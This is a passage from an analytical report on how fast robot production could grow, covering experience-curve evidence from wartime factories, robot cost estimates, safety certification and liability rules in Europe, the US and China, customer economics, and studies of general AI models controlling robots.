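where K is the usual size of a year's random ups and downs, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of years of data. For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With five years of data that noisy, a ten-year forecast has a typical error of 0.84, so the true cost could easily be 2.3 times the forecast or less than half of it.

### Evidence from wartime factories

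The Second World War offers a cleaner test of causation because the American armed forces ordered weapons to meet battlefield needs, regardless of price changes. Orders also rose and then fell, so cumulative output didn't grow steadily over time. Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling, which economies of scale can't explain.

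Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three sets of records: labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles; unit costs for more than 500 military products; and price indexes for military contracts. They estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with the passage of time. The last two columns of the table show their exponents as learning rates.

| Records | Share of the fall due to time | Learning rate from experience alone | Doublings to halve cost |
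| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour hours | 33% | 14% | 4.6 |
| Product costs | 60% | 4% | 18 |
| Contract prices | 54% | 7% | 9 |

They conclude that experience reduced costs about as much as outside progress did. This is good evidence that Wright's law is causal, but the learning rates are well below Wright's 20%. These rates may also understate what happens when a whole economy expands, because the analysis attributes lessons that one industry picks up from another to the passage of time. Those lessons could arrive faster if every industry were growing fast.

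Investment is another rival explanation. Economists used to treat the Liberty ship as the model case of learning by doing, since 16 American yards built 2,580 of these cargo ships to a standard design in four years. At the California Shipbuilding yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and the last about 475,000. Thompson (1997) found in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* that the yard had meanwhile acquired bigger cranes, more welding equipment and a larger area for building sections in advance. The original 14 berths and their facilities accounted for only a third of the government's eventual investment in the yard.

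Some of the apparent productivity gain also came from poor workmanship. More than a tenth of the Liberty ships developed fractures, and those built with less labour were more likely to crack. In a 1997 draft, Thompson attributed almost none of the gain to learning. In the version he published in 2001, he concluded more moderately that earlier researchers had overestimated learning's contribution.

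The distinction between learning and investment matters for robots. A yard that saves labour by buying cranes has replaced one cost with another. Machines are the main cost in an automated economy, so such savings would speed up growth much less than you would expect from the fall in labour hours.

### Forgetting, and lessons that stay in one plant

Earlier studies reported that the Liberty shipyards quickly lost what they had learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and found much slower forgetting.

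Forgetting would raise costs only modestly in an industry whose output doubled every year. If a factory lost 40% of its accumulated experience annually, its remaining experience would still double each year, because most of it would come from recent production. That experience would be about 71% of what it would have been without forgetting, which at a 20% learning rate would make each robot about 11% more expensive. If output were flat, however, the factory's experience could never exceed two and a half years' production, and its costs would stop falling.

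Knowledge that stays in one place may be a bigger problem. The four largest Liberty yards built the same ship, and Vice Admiral Vickery of the Maritime Commission went from one to another telling each what the others did better. Yet Argote and colleagues found only mild spillovers between yards, and an older study by Searle found that rates of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Later work on a larger set of ships found that spillovers could be important, depending on how the researchers measured them. In a study that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer review, makers of memory chips learned a lot from foreign competitors, but experience with one generation of chip helped with the next in only two of seven cases.

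### What is known about robot prices

Nobody has a trustworthy experience curve for robots. Forethought looked for one and found only a claim by the investment firm ARK Invest, without the raw data, that cost halves with every doubling of production. Forethought also cites the bank Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year and later estimated that they had recently been falling by 40% a year.

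Calculating a learning rate from a fall in price requires knowing how much cumulative production grew. If the price fell 40% while cumulative production doubled, the learning rate was 40%. If production quadrupled, it was 23%, and if production rose eightfold, it was 16%. Estimates of humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two, so the learning rate would be uncertain even with good price data.

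The price data aren't good either. 1X sells NEO for $20,000, while another manufacturer's filing lists a Chinese robot at 308,100 yuan, or about $45,000. These are different machines, so the gap between their prices doesn't measure learning. A proper curve would follow one design, or adjust for better hands and longer-lasting joints. It would also use costs instead of prices, because a company trying to win its first customers may sell robots at a loss.

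### How falling costs could speed up the doublings

Davidson and Hadshar have no experience curve for robots, so they borrow from other industries. They argue that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number will grow twice as fast. The table shows how many doublings of cumulative production it took to halve cost in each of their examples, and the equivalent fall in cost per doubling. The last column adds up all the doubling times, assuming that the number of robots initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year and that this rate doubles whenever cost halves. At the Moore's law rate, growth would speed up several times before the first doubling was complete.

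| Sector | Doublings per halving of cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Sum of all doubling times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 50–24% | 2–5 years |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 50–7% | 2–20 years |
| Energy | 2–10 | 29–7% | 4–20 years |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 29–13% | 4–10 years |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 29–7% | 4–20 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 6 years |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | 5 months |
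| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, which corresponds to learning rates of about 50% to 13%. That range leaves out the slower results for chemicals, energy and agriculture. The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and Moore's law count cumulative research spending instead of units made, so they aren't learning rates in Wright's sense. Lafond and colleagues count units, and their exponent for transistors implies 1.2 doublings per halving of cost, six times the Moore's law figure in the table.

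Take the middle case of three doublings per halving. The first three doublings take a year each. Growth is then twice as fast, so the next three take a year and a half altogether, the three after that take nine months, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

The sum never exceeds six years, no matter how many terms it has. In this calculation, the number of robots becomes infinite at six years, so physical limits must slow growth before then. If growth sped up smoothly instead of in jumps, each doubling would take 79% as long as the one before, and the total would be about 4.8 years.

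Forethought guesses that the Earth could support about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, each using 100 watts and together using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Reaching that number from 100,000 would take about 30 doublings, and the last three would take two days in total. Forethought considers doubling times of days or weeks the fastest plausible. Rats, one of its biological comparisons, can double their numbers in about six weeks. If robots could never double faster than every six weeks, all 30 doublings would take nearly eight years. The assumed fastest doubling time therefore changes the date when robots reach 10¹⁴ by only a couple of years, because the early doublings take most of the time.

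### Where the six-year figure could fail

The finite date depends on three more doublings always halving the cost, and on halving the cost always doubling the growth rate. At the wartime learning rates, halving the cost would take more than three doublings if experience were the only source of savings, which would stretch the six years to about 9, 19 or 36. Outside progress would shorten these times, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up as robots multiplied. Advanced AI might also shorten them by learning more from each robot built.

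Everything needed to make robots also has to get cheaper. Robots and chips are only a small part of Binder's automated economy, and the industries behind them, such as steelmaking and electricity, have already produced a great deal. If an industry has made 30 times its current annual output so far, its cumulative production will take about five years to double, even if annual output doubles every year. By contrast, so few humanoids have been built that their cumulative production can double in a few months. Forethought acknowledges that capital with a less favourable experience curve could hold back growth.

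Construction time also weakens the link between cost and growth. Suppose every project takes a year to build, and that without this delay the stock would double in one year. With the delay, doubling takes about 19 months. If the cost of machinery falls to one-eighth, the formula for construction delays gives a doubling time of about six months, only about a threefold improvement. To keep the acceleration going, builders would have to shorten construction as fast as manufacturers cut costs.

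### Cheaper robots and more capable robots

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Nagy and colleagues measured progress by unit cost, though they acknowledged that no single number describes a technology's performance. But the flywheel argument requires robots to become more capable, not just cheaper. Halving a robot's cost doesn't replace the person who fits gears if the robot still can't do it. Experience curves therefore support the replication loop much better than the learning loop.

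The two power laws have the same shape, so a data exponent α converts into a rate per doubling in the same way. Each doubling of useful data cuts errors by 19% if α is 0.3, which is close to Wright's 20% cost saving, but by only 7% if α is 0.1.

Even at equal rates, falling prices and falling failure rates have different effects. Halving the price of a robot doubles the number that a given budget will buy, whether the price falls from $100,000 to $50,000 or from $10,000 to $5,000. Halving a failure rate from 36% to 18% gives 28% more successful attempts, but halving it from 2% to 1% gives only 1% more. Once failures are rare, further improvements in reliability matter mostly when they let a robot work without a helper or do a job that customers wouldn't previously trust it with. Better data could therefore raise demand for robots in steps, with long periods of little change between them.

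The inputs also differ, because identical robots all count fully towards cumulative production, while a thousand recordings of the same weld are of very little use as training data.

A shared policy could, however, remove an obstacle that slowed the shipyards. Wright's law described learning within one plant, and a fast-growing industry would expand largely by opening new ones. If each new plant started from scratch, inexperienced plants would always make most of the robots, and the average cost might hardly fall. With a shared policy, robots in a new plant can start with what robots in all the others have learned. Suppose 16 equal plants pool their experience. Each then has 16 times as much to draw on, or four doublings, so at a 20% learning rate its costs would be 41% of what they would be if it learned alone.

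That 59% saving is a one-time gain. It is also an upper estimate, because cranes and reliable gear suppliers can't be copied the way a policy can, and lessons from one workstation can be wrong for another. Training on one robot's corrections, for example, ruined the stool-assembly robots' policy. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of physical capital. If robots took over that labour at the same cost, and pooling cut only that half by 59%, the total would fall by about 30%.

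## Safety certification, liability and demand as limits on deployment

A company can copy a policy to robots in a new plant in under a minute. Before the robots can work beside people, though, the manufacturer has to assess the machine, an engineer has to assess the particular job, and the employer and its insurer have to accept the remaining risk. Even then, the employer will want the robots only if they do the work more cheaply or better than it is done now.

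### From risk assessment to the first shift

Suppose a warehouse wants a humanoid to carry plastic crates along an aisle that its workers also use. The maker first defines what the robot is for and how people might predictably misuse it, such as by hanging a bag on its arm. The maker then lists the hazards. The robot could trap a hand, drop a crate, walk into someone or fall on them. For each hazard, the maker estimates how likely an injury is and how bad it would be.

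European law requires a robot's maker to design out dangers where it can, for example by using weaker motors, then to add protection such as sensors that stop the robot, and only then to rely on warnings and training. The maker usually shows that it has complied by following a published standard. Whoever installs the robot must also assess the finished workplace, because an arm that is harmless when it moves sponges may be dangerous when it moves knives.

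Most of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the installations they work in | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses, outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition in force; replacement awaiting final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | In force, but excludes robots that have to balance |
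| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance, on legs or wheels | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and it adds requirements for robots that share a space with people. It also states explicitly how reliable the safety system must be, which the old edition only implied, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*.

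No standard in force fully covers a humanoid in a factory. In its proposal for ISO 25785-1, ISO said that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around and that ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites. The ISO draft would fill part of this gap, but it covers only workplaces closed to the public, and a second part, on installing such robots safely, is still to come. If the new standard took eight years, as the revision of ISO 10218 did, an industry that doubled its output every year could grow 256-fold in the meantime. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

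Makers can sell humanoids without a dedicated standard, but they have to work out for themselves what counts as safe enough, and each customer's safety staff may want to check their reasoning from scratch.

### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

Cutting the power makes most industrial arms safe, because brakes clamp the joints and the base is bolted to the floor. A biped stays up by constantly adjusting its balance, so it can fall when the power is cut. ISO's draft covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, because a rigid robot on two small feet topples easily. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall, possibly carrying a crate, can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres.

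A biped therefore needs to get into a stable position before it cuts the power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall. But the computer, battery and leg joints all have to keep working until it is kneeling, and a fault in one of them may be the reason it needs to stop.

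A robot that stops slowly also needs more clear floor space around it. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If an arm stops in half a second, the person covers 0.8 metres. If a biped takes two seconds to kneel, the person covers 3.2 metres, so the robot has to react when the person is much further away. In a busy aisle, it might spend a good part of its shift kneeling. A wide, wheeled base avoids most of this problem but can't climb stairs.

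The right way to stop also depends on the task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should approve in advance the states an autonomous robot may end up in when it loses permission to continue. A robot helping a person lift a heavy panel, for example, shouldn't let go.

### Europe's rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked for a delay to its cybersecurity and AI requirements because many supporting standards weren't ready. The date hasn't changed, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

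Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, two of which involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such safety systems built in.

The outside assessment covers only the systems that keep people safe. A self-updating model that detects people and stops the robot would need one, but a model that folds shirts wouldn't, as long as something else protects people. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether a person detector trained with machine learning and then frozen before sale would need an assessment.

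Other requirements apply to the whole control system of a machine that is meant to keep learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and nothing it learns may change its settings in a way that could cause danger. In the original risk assessment, the manufacturer must include hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended development. The rules also require keeping a year of data on safety-related decisions and a five-year log of safety software versions.

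The limit to a defined task is a problem for the flywheel, which depends on robots taking on new jobs as their policies improve. If a crate-carrying robot learns to unload lorries, the maker must have assessed unloading before customers use the new skill. The maker also has to assess robots it keeps in its own factories, because a company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Machines specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt.

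In July 2026 the European Union also adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempted machinery from most of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should therefore need one assessment rather than two, but those designing robots now don't yet know exactly what the requirements will be.

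### Three million hours without a serious injury

A risk assessment estimates how often a robot will hurt someone, but only a very long record can confirm the estimate. Suppose serious injuries happen at random at a rate of λ per hour. Then

chance of no injury in T hours = e^(−λT)

If robots caused an average of one serious injury per million operating hours, a fleet would have about a 5% chance of operating for three million hours without one, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Three million hours without a serious injury therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take a year to reach that total if each operated for 3,000 hours. Supporting the same claim takes 4.7 million hours if one person is seriously injured during the test, and 6.3 million if two people are.

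A robot has to be much safer than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true injury rate is a third of the limit, the chance of three million hours without an injury is 37%. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

One serious injury per million hours may not be acceptable anyway, since a fleet of 100,000 robots would seriously injure 300 people a year at that rate. Deaths are rarer, so an acceptable death rate is even harder to demonstrate. American workplaces have roughly 3.5 fatal injuries a year per 100,000 full-time workers, or one per 57 million hours of work. Showing that robots kill people at a lower hourly rate would take 171 million hours without a death, or a year's work for 57,000 robots.

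The hours also have to be spent near people, because three million hours behind a fence provide almost no evidence about what would happen without it. As with the cold start in training data, developers need deployment to get the evidence that would justify it. They can reduce the problem by moving robots gradually from fenced areas to spaces shared with trained staff and then with the public, and by testing collisions on dummies, but tests can cover only the accidents that someone anticipated.

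### Certifying a policy that changes every week

The calculation assumes that the robot stays the same throughout. If engineers retrain the policy every week and each version needs its own three million hours, 52,000 robots must work the whole week to test one version, and the next version is ready by the time they finish.

The usual way around this is to separate the learned policy from the system that protects people. A small, fixed program reads certified sensors and limits the robot's speed, force and working area, whatever commands the policy sends to the motors. Engineers can then change the policy weekly while evidence for the safety layer continues to accumulate. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for keeping AI out of the safety function altogether.

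A safety layer that limits a robot's speed and stops it near people works well for an arm in a cell, where stopping in time prevents most injuries. It works less well in a kitchen, because a speed limit won't stop a robot from leaving a pan on a lit stove or handing a knife to a toddler. Avoiding those mistakes takes the kind of judgement that the policy has and the safety layer lacks. In bipeds, the balance controller arguably performs a safety function too, since it keeps the robot from falling on people, and developers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning. A maker may therefore have to freeze the legs' software and let only the arms keep learning.

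A company can also stage its releases, giving the new version to a small part of its fleet and expanding the release if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it has 100,000 robots and starts with 1% of them for a week. Those 1,000 robots work about 58,000 hours. If they cause no serious injuries, the company can conclude only that the serious injury rate is below about 52 per million hours. With a trial of this size, it can detect a disastrous version but not one that is only twice as dangerous as the last.

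Near misses provide more information because they are more common. If the old version has 100 near misses per million hours, 10% of the fleet would record about 58 in a week. A version twice as dangerous would record about 115, too many to attribute to chance. This helps only if near misses and injuries rise together, but a retrained policy could have fewer of the familiar near misses and still injure people in a new way.

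Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine may need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk enough to need extra protection. A maker that describes its retraining process and the limits on it from the start may therefore avoid a new assessment for every release. A customer that retrains the robot without the maker's involvement is less likely to avoid one, since Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

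Releasing updates less often may not slow the flywheel very much. If a company tests thoroughly and updates its fleet every three months, each improvement arrives at most three months late. That delay matters to a start-up trying to keep its first customer, but it is short compared with a robot doubling time of a year or more. Having to approve every new task separately could hold robots back for longer.

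### Who pays after an accident

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product and requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

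Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect by showing that it probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence if the defect is in software they still control, such as an update that causes a home robot to injure its owner, or if the harm results from a missing safety update. Improving a robot's policy later doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective, so a company isn't penalised simply for having a data flywheel.

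The fleet's recordings may become evidence in court. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A developer that saves every near miss for training will have a detailed record of what it knew about a problem before somebody got hurt. That record could also show that the robot wasn't at fault, but lawyers worried about liability might prefer to keep less data, which would be bad for learning.

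The directive covers harm to people and their private property, but not property used only for business, so a warehouse whose robot crushes a pallet of televisions has to rely on its contract or other law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears, which could make smaller household breakages worth claiming for.

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law, and many are late. By August 2026, three countries had finished and twelve had draft legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. EU lawmakers also disagree about whether to revive a separate set of AI liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*,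 2026).

Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers the wider liability, including harm caused by software. Insurers have little claims history for humanoids, which could make early cover expensive. Suppose a serious injury costs $1 million and an insurer charges for the highest injury rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. After 100,000 hours without an injury, that rate is 30 per million hours, so cover would cost $30 an hour, as much as many workers cost. After three million hours without an injury, it would cost $1 an hour.

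Real insurers use judgement and spread risks across many customers, so they wouldn't charge exactly this. But the example suggests that injury-free hours could create their own feedback loop, in which experience lowers premiums and lower premiums let more robots work. A manufacturer with enough money could also start this loop by promising to pay claims itself.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States relies more on liability after an accident. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and industry standards help establish what those hazards are. These include a national version of ISO 10218 and a US standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. According to ANSI, which coordinates American standards, a part of R15.08 issued in 2026 sets requirements for users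 of those robots. Injured workers usually can't sue their employer, which pays through workers' compensation, but they can sue the robot's manufacturer under state law.

An American company can therefore deploy robots sooner than a European one if it is willing to risk a lawsuit. This may be an advantage for a rich company, but a large damages award might hurt a small one more than an approval process would.

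China also has national versions of the international robot standards, and its Civil Code makes producers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. Producers that discover a danger after the sale must warn customers or recall the product. How much these rules slow Chinese manufacturers depends on how strictly inspectors and courts apply them, and on how much local governments want the factories.

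### Whether customers want the robots

A robot can pass every safety test and still cost too much for the work it does. Suppose a humanoid costs $45,000, about the Chinese price in the filing discussed earlier, and lasts three years at 3,000 hours a year. Setup costs another $90,000 for safety assessment, software connections and workplace changes. Maintenance and occasional help cost $3 an hour. The setup and hourly figures are guesses, chosen to show how the costs combine.

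The robot and its set-up cost $15 an hour over the robot's life, which brings the total to $18. If the robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour and works at the same speed, the customer saves $12 an hour. At 80% of the worker's speed, the robot does $24 worth of work an hour and still saves the customer $6. At half speed it does only $15 worth, and the customer would do better to keep the worker.

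| Change to the example, at 80% of human speed | Cost per robot-hour | Value of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $18 | $24 |
| Robot at half the price | $15.50 | $24 |
| Robot idle half the time | $33 | $24 |
| Ten robots share one set-up cost | $9 | $24 |

Halving the price of the robot helps much less than spreading the set-up cost over ten machines, and a robot that stands idle half the time loses money. This favours large customers with many identical workstations and two or three shifts, but their robots will record a lot of repetition. A small workshop with a different job every day would supply better training data, but it has to recover the set-up cost from one robot.

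Binder's six-week payback leaves out set-up costs and idle time. In the example at 80% speed, the customer recovers its $135,000 after about 6,400 hours, or a little over two years. AI that can set up robots by itself would bring the two payback times closer together.

Most humanoids haven't had to pass this test. The main buyers have been laboratories, universities and data-collection centres, which want robots to study or train. Elon Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus robots were doing "useful work" in Tesla's factories, Electrek reports. Tesla's planned Optimus Academy would use robots equal to 20–40% of annual worldwide humanoid shipments, at the rate IDC counted in the first half of 2026. Such robots produce training data, but the industry can't keep doubling through sales to buyers who are still trying to make robots useful.

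Investors are paying for much of the growth in the meantime. Lichtenberg cites figures from Dealroom, which tracks start-ups, showing that venture investment in humanoid companies reached nearly $12 billion by late November 2026, more than double the full-year record set in 2025. By comparison, selling 50,000 humanoids in a year at $45,000 each would bring in $2.25 billion. Investment on that scale can fund the industry for a few years while the robots improve, but it could also fall quickly if they don't.

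Some finished robots also remain unsold. Unitree's booked sales in 2025 were 9% below its production, but ordinary delays between manufacture, delivery and payment could explain that gap, so it isn't good evidence of a glut. Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse-robot company Dexory, suggests a stricter test of demand. He told Lichtenberg that anybody can put together a demonstration, and that what counts is a robot that has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two.

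### How much this could slow a takeoff

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if its abilities improve fast. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption takes time because organisations have to change how they work, and it takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric motors, a process that took decades.

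Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment, but thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. He argues that if one American state bans the robots, factories will open in another, and if the US holds back, China will have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will have four times the output. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like new machines, because they can fit into existing jobs.

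This disagreement is partly about which kind of delay matters. A safety standard that arrives three years late postpones everything by three years, but growth afterwards can be just as fast. A delay that recurs for every new factory lowers the growth rate. If the stock of robots and factories would otherwise double every year, the earlier formula for construction delays implies that a six-month approval for each new site lengthens the doubling time to about 16 months. Ten doublings would then take over 13 years instead of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for recurring delays, such as redesigning each workplace, and Binder's is strongest for one-off obstacles.

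Electricity is a useful precedent for old factories, but less so for new ones. An owner who builds a plant for robots from the start has no existing layout to change and few workers to retrain. Such a plant also needs few people on the floor, so most of the safety problems in this section are reduced to protecting repair crews and visitors. A government that wanted rapid industrial growth could allow closed robot factories without allowing humanoids in homes.

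Competition between countries would therefore strengthen the replication loop more than the learning loop. Robots encounter the most variety in homes and small businesses, but these are also the places where they work closest to untrained people and where governments have the least to gain from lowering safety standards to keep up with a rival.

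## What advanced AI would change in the loop

A factory closed to people still needs robots that can do the work. The learning rates measured so far come from today's training methods, which depend on a lot of human labour. Much better AI could learn more from each hour of data or take over that labour. It might also control robots well from the start, in which case nobody would need the fleet's recordings.

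### Whether a capable remote worker could run a robot

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs range from mechanical engineering to animation, and he thinks that mastering all of them takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. He also points out that people already do a lot with crude machines. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch. If he is right, AI could operate robots without a large fleet gathering experience first.

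Skill could then spread quickly. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) notes that a general model running in a data centre could use any robot with an internet connection, perhaps after only a software update.

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that developers can train on, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Their point matters most if AI has to learn physical skills from physical data. Binder's claim depends on which remote jobs count. If they include operating a robot from a teleoperation centre, the claim is true almost by definition, but AI may not meet that standard until long after it masters desk work. An animator can spend an hour on one second of movement, so an AI that animates well may still react too slowly to catch a slipping cup.

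### Slow thinking and fast movement

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that general models were too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time. That takes about 83 commands a second, while the models tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, but still no model got a humanoid up from the floor, so speed wasn't the only problem.

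The models did better when they wrote a program to move the joints. Several of their programs kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. Some models could also train a walking policy in simulation within four hours. An AI that builds its own fast controllers doesn't have to react in a hundredth of a second, just as a person driving a walking robot leaves balance to the robot's software. I think this is a good answer to the speed objection where simulations are accurate, but they often aren't for touch and friction.

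Newer general models are much better at choosing robot movements directly. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks without training it on robot data for those tasks. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.5. It beat all 40 public robot policies on the same benchmark, although it also received written task descriptions that they didn't. Its results varied widely between tasks. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, against less than 1% for the best robot policy, but it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time.

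*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, by the robotics company Galbot (2026), compared three approaches in simulation: Astra alone, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy alone, and a combination in which Astra reviewed and corrected π0.5's proposed movements.

| Test, ten tasks each | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly picking and placing with one arm (success) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
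| Longer two-armed tasks (success) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Binder's view fits the top row well. In the bottom row, robot data still matter a lot, since π0.5 had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task and scored far higher than Astra. Adding Astra helped even though it changed only 12% of the movements.

General progress may improve some of these abilities without any robots. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) found that Astra's success depended more on locating objects than on working out joint movements. Sharper images alone raised its success rate on 20 simulated tasks from 65% to 83%. *VIA* (2026) tested a way for general models to operate robots and reported success rates of 38%, 73% and 100% with three increasingly capable OpenAI models.

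Real arms are harder to control, and Zhang's team stopped its hardware tests after Astra's movements damaged equipment. But in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose agent wrote programs for a real robot as it worked. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which included throwing at a target and folding towels.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) tested nine general models on the same pair of real arms. The best average score, including credit for partial progress, was 48%. Record scores had doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026, but 48% can double only once more, so the trend can't show when the models will become reliable. The fastest version of Astra completed 54 task steps per hour at $4.51 each, or about $245 an hour. The cheapest model cost about $5 an hour but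 took four minutes per step. The lowest cost per step fell sixfold in two months, so price may not be an obstacle for long.

### Workers who take instructions from AI

If robots need a lot of physical data, AI could help collect it from people. Davidson and Hadshar expect a period of AI-directed human labour before fully automated factories. Manual workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch and advise them as they worked. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This requires only smarter AI, so it could begin before good robots exist.

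They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. More productive workers would raise output by a factor of about two, better-run organisations by about three, and office workers moving into manual jobs by about two. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. They base the estimate for workers on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the estimate for organisations on evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as average ones.

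Multiplying these factors probably overstates the gain. The best firms are productive partly because they hire better workers and own better machines, and AI advice can't supply the machines. Doubling a factory's workforce also won't double its output unless it has spare equipment.

The recordings could matter more for the learning loop than the extra output. Ten million workers wearing cameras for 2,000 hours a year would record 20 billion hours, compared with 300 million for a fleet of 100,000 robots. The AI's instructions would identify what each worker was trying to do, and the AI could tell workers to use an unusual grip or a different tool when the training data lacked variety. Phones would not record force or touch, so some workers would need sensor gloves. Workers might refuse to be recorded, especially if they expected the recordings to train their replacements.

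### Taking over the fleet's human jobs

The phone-packing fleet needed roughly one person for every four or five robots, mostly to judge attempts and reset the boxes. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) gave much of this work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. The agents used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write software that judged each attempt, and they also wrote routines that put the objects back. People gave feedback during this set-up, but afterwards the agents chose the experiments, rewrote the training code and improved the policies by themselves on up to eight two-armed robot stations.

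The resulting policies succeeded up to 99% of the time at jobs such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie, but a single attempt could include eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on each one 44% of the time would also reach 99%. They weren't independent, because the robot could respond to what had just gone wrong. The pin policy also had to pass a test of 50 successes in a row.

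Adding robots sped up the research, but less than proportionally. Learning to push a block into place took about five hours with one robot and about two with eight. With more robots, the agents spent more time reading one another's results while their robots stood idle, and their compute use grew faster than the number of robots.

Resets are easiest when the robot can undo what it did. In *RADAR* (2026), a vision-language model plans the task and its reversal together, so the robot puts objects back in the reverse of the order it moved them. If it fails to restore the scene, it starts the next attempt from the scene as it is. Reversal won't work for a cut zip tie or a glued joint, which need fresh materials. *RESET* (2026) avoids most physical resets by having agents practise in a simulation built from one real demonstration. The skills they learned succeeded in 80% of 280 trials on four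 kinds of real robot.

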